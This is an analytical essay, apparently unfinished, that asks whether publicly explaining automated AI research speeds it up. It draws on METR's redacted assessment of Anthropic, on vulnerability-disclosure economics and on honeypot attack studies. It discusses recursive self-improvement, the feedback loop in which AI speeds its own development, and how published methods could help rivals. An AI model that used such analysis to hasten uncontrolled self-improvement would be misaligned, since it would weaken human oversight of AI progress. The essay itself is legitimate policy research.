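# Does publicly explaining automated AI research speed it up? Evidence from vulnerability disclosure

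## Automated AI research, what is public about it, and how software flaws are disclosed

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do a substantial part of the work of designing, building and testing new AI systems. The leading AI companies already practise it. Journalists, independent researchers and the companies themselves have explained it publicly, in accounts that range from a plain statement of the idea to detailed internal figures. These accounts help voters and regulators see what the companies are doing, but they may also help or encourage others who want to do the same. Some readers would welcome that because they expect faster AI progress to bring better medicine and cheaper science, while others fear that AI will improve faster than anyone can learn to control it. The question here is how much public explanation changes the pace of automated AI research, and in which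 direction, not whether a faster pace would be good.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had invited the evaluators in and kept the right to redact anything that was not already public. The evaluators wrote that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for their conclusions. Anthropic said it removed the confidential details because they "could accelerate other AI developers."

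According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from August 12 to October 29. It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. The commentator Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

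METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators said they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 times or 3 times, and they did not all agree.

Readers can inspect only one part of the evidence, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. METR found that these scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models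 from all developers in the calculation. METR suggested the drop could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

The public evidence makes an acceleration likely but leaves its size uncertain. The firmer judgement, "about twice", is based partly on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considered the central finding significant, but warned that nobody knows how well results on tasks with clear answers carry over to messier work.

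METR also guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thought that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that the staff as a whole had no agreed view.

Anthropic let METR publish its headline conclusions, the trend in the composite score, the 80 percent guess and a good deal of what staff had said in interviews and informal polls. METR could not publish key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more the company gets from the same computing power through better methods), or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw,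 which includes separate figures for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are also missing from the public version. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text.

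The redactions are weak evidence about the effect of publication. Anthropic's staff know better than any outsider what a rival could use, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that the details could show other labs how to go faster. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it ordinary commercial reasons to keep its figures from competitors. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, gave both reasons in a letter of December 4 to a House of Commons committee that had asked about the redactions. White wrote that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White refused to give the committee the unredacted text, conceded that this made METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. METR recorded the company's rationale without endorsing it. Nobody has estimated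 how much faster a rival would have gone with the redacted details.

### How AI research feeds on itself

In developing a new model, engineers broadly write the code and run the machines, while researchers decide which experiments are worth running and interpret the results. A few years ago people did all of this by hand. Then they began to paste in short pieces of code from chatbots. Now they give whole jobs to agents, AI systems that can run code, check the results and continue working for hours. A researcher at Anthropic told METR that some ideas used to go untested because the coding alone would have taken a day or two, and that staff now try far more of them with AI help.

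This creates a feedback loop in which a better model does more research, the extra research leads to better methods, and better methods produce a better model. Anthropic and others call the end point recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. According to METR, the companies have not reached this point, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers spoke of "signs of life".

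Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much is lost at each step. According to Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, somewhat better models have recently supplied much more research labour. Davidson reads METR's result as ruling out the view that, if computing power for experiments stays fixed, extra labour stops helping almost at once, but not the view that compute will limit progress later. Davidson finds the evidence on how much models improve for a given research effort only a little more favourable to acceleration than before. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, examines two obstacles at length: limited compute restricts how many experiments can run side by side, and training each new generation can take months. It concludes that both would slow progress but that there are plausible ways around them.

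Cotra roughly estimates how much labour the loop may already involve. A model's capability depends on training compute and on methods. If capability is improving twice as fast while compute grows at its old pace, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, say two to three times. Methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of labour when compute is fixed, so labour must have grown roughly four to nine times. Cotra then allows for good ideas getting harder to find and arrives at about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times, though they voted with emoji in a chat channel and METR gave the result little weight.

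Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that AI accounts for so much of the acceleration. A company whose researchers have become far more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and METR had excluded only faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. On that formula, doubling labour alone raises progress by about 46 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Counting the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

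Publication would help a rival less if Tadepalli is right, because a rival who read everything Anthropic knows about automated research would still need the chips. If METR's 80 percent is closer to the truth, the rival could get further with only that knowledge and access to good models.

### What is already public

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. Companies have since made automating AI research a stated aim. In October 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave a 60 percent or greater chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028, and said he based this view on publicly available information.

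The most useful document is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 with previously unreleased figures. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain because it counts lines of code, not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI.

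Other figures in the essay come from less subjective tests. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic also asked a team of agents to work on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

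Anthropic says people keep a clear lead in choosing what to work on, though it has evidence that the lead is shrinking. It asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong track. Its best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 percent of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong, the test is better for comparing models with each other than for comparing them with people.

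The companies disagree about what openness does. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it. Eleven months later, Anthropic withheld information about it on the ground that sharing would speed others up. Both positions can be right, since a regulator may recognize a danger from the same figure that a competitor learns from. Anthropic has also publicly called for restraint. Scientific American reported its view that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace in September, while METR was still at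 work.

Company statements can also lag behind what the company knows. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two but allowed that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI automation could plausibly explain the doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing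 on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

Outsiders have added their own analysis, and some of them learned a good deal from METR. Davidson, who has written about this feedback loop for years, wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. Mowshowitz was surprised that people were surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying loudly for months that their private information pointed this way. Both reactions bear on the common claim that publication tells informed people nothing new. The general warning was already public, yet a measurement still changed the views of specialists who had heard it. However, those specialists study AI companies, and a change in their beliefs does not mean that any competitor has changed what it builds.

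### Four levels of explanation

"Public explanation" covers things as different as a newspaper column and a program that anyone can download. We sort them into four levels by what a reader can do afterwards.

| Level | What the reader gets | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The idea | Knowledge that AI can do AI research, and that companies are trying | Clark's forecast |
| Measurements | How far it has gone and how fast it is moving | Anthropic's 80 percent of code; METR's 1.9 times |
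| Methods | How to do it | An account of how a company divides research among agents, or of which changes to training paid off |
| Working code | The means to do it at once | A program that sets agents to work on research tasks |

The levels run from least to most directly usable, but Anthropic's redactions suggest that the risk of speeding others up does not rise steadily from one level to the next. Much of what the company removed, including intermediate measures, estimates of progress and forecasts, belongs to the second level. Yet it freely released other measurements, such as the share of code that Claude writes, and allowed publication of METR's headline figure, with which White's letter says the company broadly agrees. The difference is probably how much each number reveals about method. A competitor can learn from "twice as fast" that the effort is worthwhile, but a breakdown by stage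 of training would also show it where to look, and could save it months of experiments on the stages that yield little.

A single document can also span levels. Anthropic's account of the agents that worked on the supervision problem is mostly measurement, but it mentions that the agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. This is the beginning of a method, though a competent engineer could have guessed that much.

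### How software flaws are disclosed

People who work on software security have argued over a similar question for decades, using a few precise terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. An exploit is a working means of using a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. For example, Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic, and it became public in April 2014. OpenSSL let one computer check that its connection to another was alive by sending a short message and asking for it back. The vulnerability was that OpenSSL did not check whether the message was as long as the sender claimed. An exploit sent a tiny message, claimed it was long, and collected whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords. The patch added the missing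 length check.

Someone who finds a vulnerability can publish it to everyone at once, whether or not a patch exists, which is called full disclosure. Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993, became a well-known place to do this. Defenders of full disclosure said that software makers didn't act on private reports until publicity forced them to, that users had a right to protect themselves, and that serious attackers often knew about the flaws already. Critics replied that most attackers didn't know about the flaws and learned of them from the published reports. Many researchers and companies now follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker first and the public later, usually once a patch is ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014, gives makers 90 days to produce a patch and publishes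 the flaw if they miss the deadline.

A patch protects only those who install it, and many people install patches late or never. Publishing a vulnerability therefore starts a race between attackers and users, even when the maker has a patch ready. Researchers measure this race by the time to exploit, which is the time from a vulnerability's publication to its first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first.

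Vulnerability disclosure is a useful comparison because people have measured the effects of publication there. Public catalogues record when each vulnerability was published. Security companies run sensors that log attacks, so a researcher can count the attacks on a given flaw before and after publication, and can compare flaws published with full details to those published with few. Automated AI research has no comparable data. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, they keep their progress private, and no log records when a competitor read something and changed its plans.

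The four levels roughly correspond to kinds of information about software flaws. A bare notice that a program has a flaw resembles the idea, a technical description of the flaw resembles a method, and an exploit is working code. Measurements fit less well, because an attacker can learn from a count of vulnerable machines how much there is to gain from an attack, but little about how to carry it out.

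The two fields also differ in larger ways. An attacker with a working exploit may need only a laptop, whereas a company that wants to automate AI research needs skilled staff and many chips, so the same amount of information may make less difference. But once a software maker has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, the published details can do much less harm, and nobody can issue a patch against a competitor's better research methods. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who compared the two fields in 2020, warned against applying the security field's conclusions directly to AI for reasons like these.

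Even the compromise of coordinated disclosure applies only partly to automated AI research. METR's arrangement with Anthropic resembles the private stage, in which an outside party and the company examine the evidence before the public does. But Anthropic has set no date for releasing the evidence it redacted, whereas Project Zero's private stage ends on a known date.

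## How a publication can change the pace of others' work

A published account of automated AI research changes the pace of the field only if someone works differently because of it. Economists have modelled this for software attacks, where the steps from a publication to its effect are easier to see.

### Why publishing a flaw can raise or lower attacks

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, treated attackers as people who compare costs with gains. In their model an attacker chooses computers at random. A share n of users have a given vulnerability and a share θ of those have correctly patched it, so an attack succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). Each success is worth ρ to the attacker. The attacker pays C₀ once to write or obtain an exploit, then c for every attack. Since every attack brings the same expected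 profit, anyone who attacks at all will launch as many attacks as possible, up to a limit κ. Attacking pays if

C₀ < κ × (ρn(1 − θ) − c),

or in words, if a working exploit costs less than the attacker expects to gain by using it to the full.

C₀ varies from one attacker to the next, because some are skilled programmers and others, the so-called script kiddies, can only run what somebody else has written. Let F be the share of attackers for whom attacking pays. If there are N attackers and a share m of them know about the vulnerability, then

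attacks = N × m × κ × F.

Publication raises m, so attacks should jump. F may also rise over time, as exploit code spreads and C₀ falls. But publication warns users too, and those who protect themselves make attacks less likely to succeed, which lowers F. A patch raises θ, so fewer attacks succeed, but it also gives attackers information about the flaw, which can make an exploit cheaper to develop. If the flaw was secret until then, the patch also reveals that it exists.

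Publishing a flaw can raise or lower the number of attacks, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers, 10 percent know about a flaw, and exploiting it is worthwhile for 20 percent of those who know. If each of those 20 attackers launches 50 attacks, there are 1,000 attacks. The software's maker then publishes the flaw with a patch, and awareness rises to 50 percent. If users patch so quickly that exploiting the flaw is now worthwhile for only 2 percent of those who know, attacks fall to 500. If users are slow and the share falls only to 10 percent, attacks rise to 2,500. The outcome depends on how fast users patch and how much attackers learn, neither of which can be worked out from theory. Arora and colleagues called theoretical models "inconclusive" for this reason and turned to records of real attacks. They also ignored competition between attackers, although a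 computer that one attacker already controls is worth less to the next.

For AI research, N becomes the number of organisations that might automate it, m the share that take the possibility seriously, and F the share that expect to earn more from automation than it costs to get working. A newspaper column can raise m, while working code lowers the cost and so raises F. The other two terms fit less well. κ is a fixed limit in the attacker model, but publicity about automated research can attract investors, whose money buys chips that let each organisation do more. θ has no close equivalent because nobody can patch a competitor's research methods, though regulation could slowly reduce what a follower gains from them.

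### Who can use what they read

The attacker model counts everyone who knows about a flaw, however they learned of it. To find the effect of one publication, we also need to know what its readers would have known without it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this counterfactual possession. Without the publication, would-be attackers might still discover the knowledge themselves, get it from one another, or read it in somebody else's publication. Shevlane and Dafoe would ignore that last possibility when deciding whether to publish, but it still matters for predicting a publication's effect.

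A publication speeds up a reader's work only if the reader lacks the knowledge and is able to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether potential attackers will read and understand the research, and how much more they would need in order to apply it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a large investment and much more know-how. They also ask whether knowledge meant for defence can be used for attack. Knowledge from AI research often has a similar double use. For example, developers can train agents on a test that evaluators designed to measure how well agents do research.

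Publication matters most to people of intermediate ability, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. The most capable readers could have worked it out themselves, and the least capable cannot use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what is published. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, which they call the Einstein case, the zone includes very capable readers. If the publication is an exploit that anyone can run, the zone extends down to script kiddies.

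Different parts of a publication help different readers. A scientific insight is most useful to strong researchers who would not quite have reached it themselves. Code is most useful to weaker researchers, since strong ones can rebuild it from the paper. A trained model's weights, the numbers that training produces, help those who cannot afford the training. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version to show that holding it back was futile. Their success is good evidence about the effect of withholding code and weights, but poor evidence about the effect of withholding an insight, because the students worked from what OpenAI had already explained. Shevlane and Dafoe note more generally that many people may be able to recreate a model from a paper when very few could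 have had the idea in it.

The zone may be nearly empty for a plain description of automated AI research, because companies with the staff and chips to act on it have mostly heard of it, and hobbyists who haven't heard of it lack the chips. Working code for managing research agents would help well-funded followers with little experience running them. The details that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment look more like the Einstein case. Another leading company could gain the most from them because it already has everything else it needs to use them.

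### What the other side learns

Publication also informs people who want to prevent harm. The law professor Peter Swire began with two slogans that cannot both be right in every case: "there is no security through obscurity", from computer experts, and "loose lips sink ships", from the Second World War. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of Swire's 2004 article, whether disclosure helps security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

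| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

Open-source software belongs in the top left if hackers can find its flaws anyway and outside programmers help fix them. The location of a minefield belongs in the bottom right, because publishing it would show the enemy where not to walk without teaching the army that laid it anything.

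*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft, explains when secrecy lasts. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but it won't catch the second if the first survived and told his friends. Secrecy fails quickly where attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, as they can with a firewall that thousands of companies use. AI research falls between the pit and the firewall. Nobody can stop a rival from experimenting with ways to automate research, and every experiment teaches it something. But large experiments take money and time, and rivals have little reason to share the results, so a method should stay secret longer than a flaw in a firewall.

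How much attackers learn by themselves is hard to judge from outside. The security specialist Adam Shostack made this criticism in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), and warned that defenders who underestimate it make bad decisions. Swire had compared open-source advocates' belief that disclosure is harmless to the strongest version of the efficient-market hypothesis, in which share prices reflect all information, including private information. Shostack replied that attackers need only enough information, not all of it, and that nobody knows how well the underground market in such information works. Swire accepted that if partial information is enough, attackers are closer to fully informed than the comparison suggests, which weakens the case for secrecy. Information also spreads informally in the AI industry, for example when researchers change employers, and outsiders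 know little about how much spreads this way.

Defenders can gain from a publication even when they already know the facts, because it may force somebody to act. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) studies when governments should release information that terrorists might use. Reports by the US Government Accountability Office on weak defences at commercial nuclear power plants gave potential attackers some information, but they were also key to overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards. An explanation of automated AI research could have a similar effect if it leads a regulator to require tests or a company to slow down. Any resulting delay should be subtracted from the time the explanation saves competitors.

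### Ideas, data and attention

A publication can also matter when nobody learns anything new from it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) calls this an attention hazard and distinguishes it from data hazards and idea hazards. A data hazard arises when specific details create a risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard arises when a general idea is enough. For example, a well-prepared engineer may need only the idea of using fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when people point to something that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless methods, so public worry about one, such as viral weapons, can mark it out as promising.

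An investor or research director also has to search among many possible projects, most of which will fail. Bostrom's argument suggests that repeated discussion of automated AI research could lead them to give it higher priority, even if they learn nothing new from it. This is only a suggestion, because Bostrom catalogued possible harms without trying to judge how common or serious they are.

The categories help separate the four levels of explanation, though imperfectly. Methods and code carry data hazards, while stating the idea plainly now mostly draws attention to it. A measurement can add knowledge or draw attention, depending on the reader. METR's headline figure gives new information to a company that doubts whether automated research works at all. Bostrom notes that merely showing a nuclear bomb to be possible makes others more likely to succeed in building one. A company that is already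 convinced learns little from the figure but may feel more urgency.

Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. When Anthropic publicly explained why it had made redactions, it also told other developers that there was something worth finding.

### Two formulas for days saved

We need a common unit to combine these effects, and the simplest is days. A publication saves ten days if frontier AI reaches a given point ten days earlier than it would have without the publication.

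Take a company that lacks a useful method and reads about it h days before it would have found it by other means. During those h days it works faster by a proportion g, so it gets through (1 + g) × h days' worth of work and finishes g × h days ahead. After that it would have had the method anyway, and the lead stops growing. For instance, a method that makes research 5 percent faster and arrives 100 days early saves the company five days. Allowing for the chance that the company already knew the method, the chance that it fails to use it, and the company's importance to the frontier, and then adding up over all groups, gives

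days saved through knowledge = the sum over groups of w × q × r × g × h.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| w | The group's weight in the frontier's pace; the weights of all groups add up to 1 |
| q | The chance that the group lacks the item when it appears |
| r | The chance that a group lacking the item absorbs it and acts on it |
| g | The proportional gain in the group's pace from using it |
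| h | The head start, in days |

Here q and h together measure counterfactual possession, and r measures absorption. The Goldilocks zone is the reason for multiplying within each group before adding. Suppose an expert group has a 10 percent chance of lacking an item and a 90 percent chance of using it if publication supplies it, while a novice group has a 90 percent chance of lacking it and a 10 percent chance of using it. In each group, the chance that publication makes a difference is 9 percent. Averaging the two groups first would give 50 percent for both figures, and so a 25 percent chance, nearly three times too high.

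The weight w is the hardest to judge. If one company is far ahead, its followers may gain a great deal from a publication and still have little effect on when the frontier moves. Their weight is larger if they publish discoveries that the leader uses, or if they come close enough to make the leader hurry. A group that would never have found a method itself gains from it only until better methods replace it, so the head start h should end at that point.

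Attention works through the amount of effort instead. If a publication raises research effort by a proportion e for D days, then

days saved through attention = λ × e × D,

where λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort. Strictly, this holds for small increases. The effort must also be additional: if a team drops other AI research to work on automation, only the difference between the two projects counts.

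λ appears in a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure it, gives the growth rate of a technology as proportional to I^λ × A^(−β), where I is research effort, A is the technology's current level, and β reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 in its calculations, following work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the whole economy. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses 0.4 for software when deriving another of its default values.

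The right value of λ also depends on what kind of effort increases. In Tadepalli's formula, λ is 0.55 for labour alone but 1 for labour and research compute together. New interest that brings in researchers but no extra compute would then save a little over half as many days as interest that brings both.

β does not appear in the attention formula because the unit is days. Extra effort uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the field still passes through the same ideas in the same order and has simply moved further along.

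The whole estimate is then

net days saved = days saved through knowledge + days saved through attention − days of delay from better oversight.

The result is negative if oversight adds more delay than the other two terms remove. Each change should be counted only once. If a company reads about a method and hires 50 people to exploit it, the effect of the method counts under g and the effect of the new staff counts under e.

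### What the formulas leave out

How much capability a competitor gains from a saved day depends on how fast AI is improving. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study this using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. If a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1 percent, counting the research that better models do, progress accelerates even with no more people or chips. A competitor's five-day lead would then mean a growing gap in capability. Below that threshold, again with no more people or chips, the gap shrinks in percentage terms.

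Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises AI research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. The estimate relies on engineers' reported gains from AI and on very uncertain data, so it is only weak evidence that the loop cannot yet sustain itself.

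The formulas also treat g and λ as fixed, although both depend on what else a company has. A company with enough chips to run ten research agents gains little from instructions for running a thousand. Cunningham and colleagues list people, data and several uses of compute as possible bottlenecks. To measure them, they would like AI companies to publish how fast algorithms are improving, how research spending is divided among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI, all of which they consider feasible to share. Anthropic did not let METR publish its estimates of algorithmic progress, so some of the evidence needed to judge the effect of publication is not public.

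Over several years, openness can change how much research companies do. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), expected the release of existing research to speed up its use, though only slightly because so much was already public. A rule that forced every company to be open might slow progress, since companies would earn less from new ideas and might invest less in finding them. But openness would also save researchers from repeating one another's work, and companies would still do some research in order to understand other people's. Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger. A single developer's choice to be more open seemed more likely to speed up progress, because it leaves other companies' rewards mostly intact. Public explanation is closer to that case, though a journalist who revealed a company's best method would reduce what the company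 earned from it.

Competition can also make the attention effect, e, negative. A company that learns how far ahead its rival is may decide that it cannot catch up and put its money elsewhere, in which case the publication slows the field down. Bostrom's main worry was that openness would make the race closer and lead developers to accept more risk to stay ahead, which a count of days doesn't measure.

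## What happened to attacks after flaws were made public

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to measure how publishing a software flaw affects attacks, either by counting attacks before and after publication or by comparing flaws that became public in different ways. Most found that publication makes attacks happen sooner. They disagree about whether it also increases the total number of attacks, and the evidence behind several of the best-known figures is weaker than it appears.

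### Three flaws from the 1990s

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) examined the three flaws with the most reported incidents between 1996 and 1999 in the files of the CERT Coordination Center, which collected reports of computer break-ins and issued public warnings. One flaw was in phf, a small program that came with two popular web servers and let visitors look up staff phone numbers. It failed to filter out the line-break character, so visitors could add their own commands and the server would run them.

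Jennifer Myers posted the details of the phf flaw to the Bugtraq mailing list on February 5, 1996, and within weeks IBM and two response teams had explained how to fix it. There were few break-ins until August, two months after somebody released a script that automated the attack. They continued until November 1998, more than two and a half years after the fix. A flaw in mail servers and another in the software that translates internet names into addresses followed a similar course, and the first known script appeared about two months after publication. For a second flaw in the same mail software, an anonymous poster released the details and a script on the same day.

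In the phf case, publication came well before the main wave of attacks, but the files can't show what would have happened without publication. Victims reported a break-in only if they noticed it and were willing to admit it. Arbaugh and colleagues also warned that attackers and administrators both get bored with an old flaw, so a fall in reports may not mean an equal fall in attacks. They studied the three most reported flaws, which are unlikely to be typical.

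### Fourteen decoy computers

Arora and colleagues avoided the reporting problem by using honeypots, decoy computers with no real work to do, so almost any traffic they receive is suspicious. Fourteen honeypots with different operating systems recorded traffic during nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers drew 328 flaws at random from a public catalogue and searched the recordings for signatures, traffic patterns that indicate an attempt to use a particular flaw. For each period, they classed every flaw as secret, published without a patch, or patched. A secret flaw was one that had not yet appeared in any public forum, though some attackers might have known of it.

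Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws during the study, and only 153 of the 2,952 combinations of flaw and period included an attack. Every average therefore depends on a few heavily attacked flaws. Secret flaws had a slightly higher raw average than published ones, at 0.55 attacks per host per day compared with 0.45.

To isolate the effect of publication, the researchers took the change in attacks on published flaws from one period to the next and subtracted the change for flaws that were still secret. This removes any rise or fall common to both groups. They reported that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per host per day, with a standard error of 0.33, so an increase this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

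That figure appears to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from an average of 2.24 in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the paper's table lists the change as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the averages in the same table imply an effect of about 0.27. Even this smaller effect comes from a single interval, between the first and second periods, when average attacks on secret flaws fell from 2.38 to 0.11. The first average has a standard error of 2.22, so one or two flaws probably accounted for most of it. Without that interval, the effect is about −0.06, which is practically zero.

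The comparison also includes few flaws that had only just been published. About 80 flaws were public without a patch in every period. The secret group shrank from 38 to 5 while the patched group grew by 34, so most newly published flaws seem to have received a patch at the same time or soon after. The attacked flaws in the published group had been public for 899 days on average. The calculation therefore mostly compares the trend for old, well-known flaws with the trend for secret ones.

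Arora and colleagues preferred a regression with fixed effects, which compares each flaw with itself at different times and adjusts for periods when attacks were high or low across all flaws. In this regression, secret flaws drew 0.28 fewer attacks per host per day than patched ones, and published flaws drew 0.17 fewer. Publishing a secret flaw therefore added about 0.11 attacks per host per day. The paper gives no standard error for that difference, but the two estimates have standard errors of 0.14 and 0.09, so the true effect could easily be zero.

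| Method | Effect of publishing a secret flaw | Effect of patching a published flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes over time, as reported | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Changes over time, recalculated from the reported averages | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| Regression comparing different flaws | +0.17 | −0.50 |
| Regression comparing each flaw with itself | +0.11 | +0.17 |

All figures are attacks per host per day. The effect of publishing gets smaller down the table but stays positive. The effect of patching changes sign, for several reasons. The −0.48 comes from the same error as the 0.74 and nearly disappears when that error is corrected. The −0.50 compares different flaws, and those without patches were unusual to begin with. Attackers used 24 percent of the flaws that never got a patch, but only 9 percent of those counted as patched. Some of the unpatched flaws were in products whose makers had gone out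 of business. Comparing different flaws attributes differences like these to patching.

In the fixed-effects regression, which removes lasting differences between flaws, the estimated effect of a patch on attacks turns positive. That fits the attacker model, in which a patch can help attackers as well as users. But this regression gives only the average effect over the whole time after a patch. When Arora and colleagues added the time since publication and the time since the patch, they found that attacks on an already published flaw dropped sharply when the patch came out, then gradually rose. The two regressions measure different effects, since a patch can lower attacks on the day it appears and still leave a higher average over the following months.

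The version with time added predicts that a patch removes about 31 attacks a day on average, but published flaws drew fewer than one attack per host per day in the data. The predicted levels are therefore not believable, though the pattern over time may be.

On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication for flaws published without a patch and 16 days after for flaws published with one. The researchers took this as a sign that patches help attackers build exploits. That may be right, but both averages are rough. The honeypots recorded on only 58 days, with a gap of several months in the middle of 2003, and would have missed any first attack that came during a gap. The averages also leave out every flaw that nobody attacked.

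### Alerts from 960 firms

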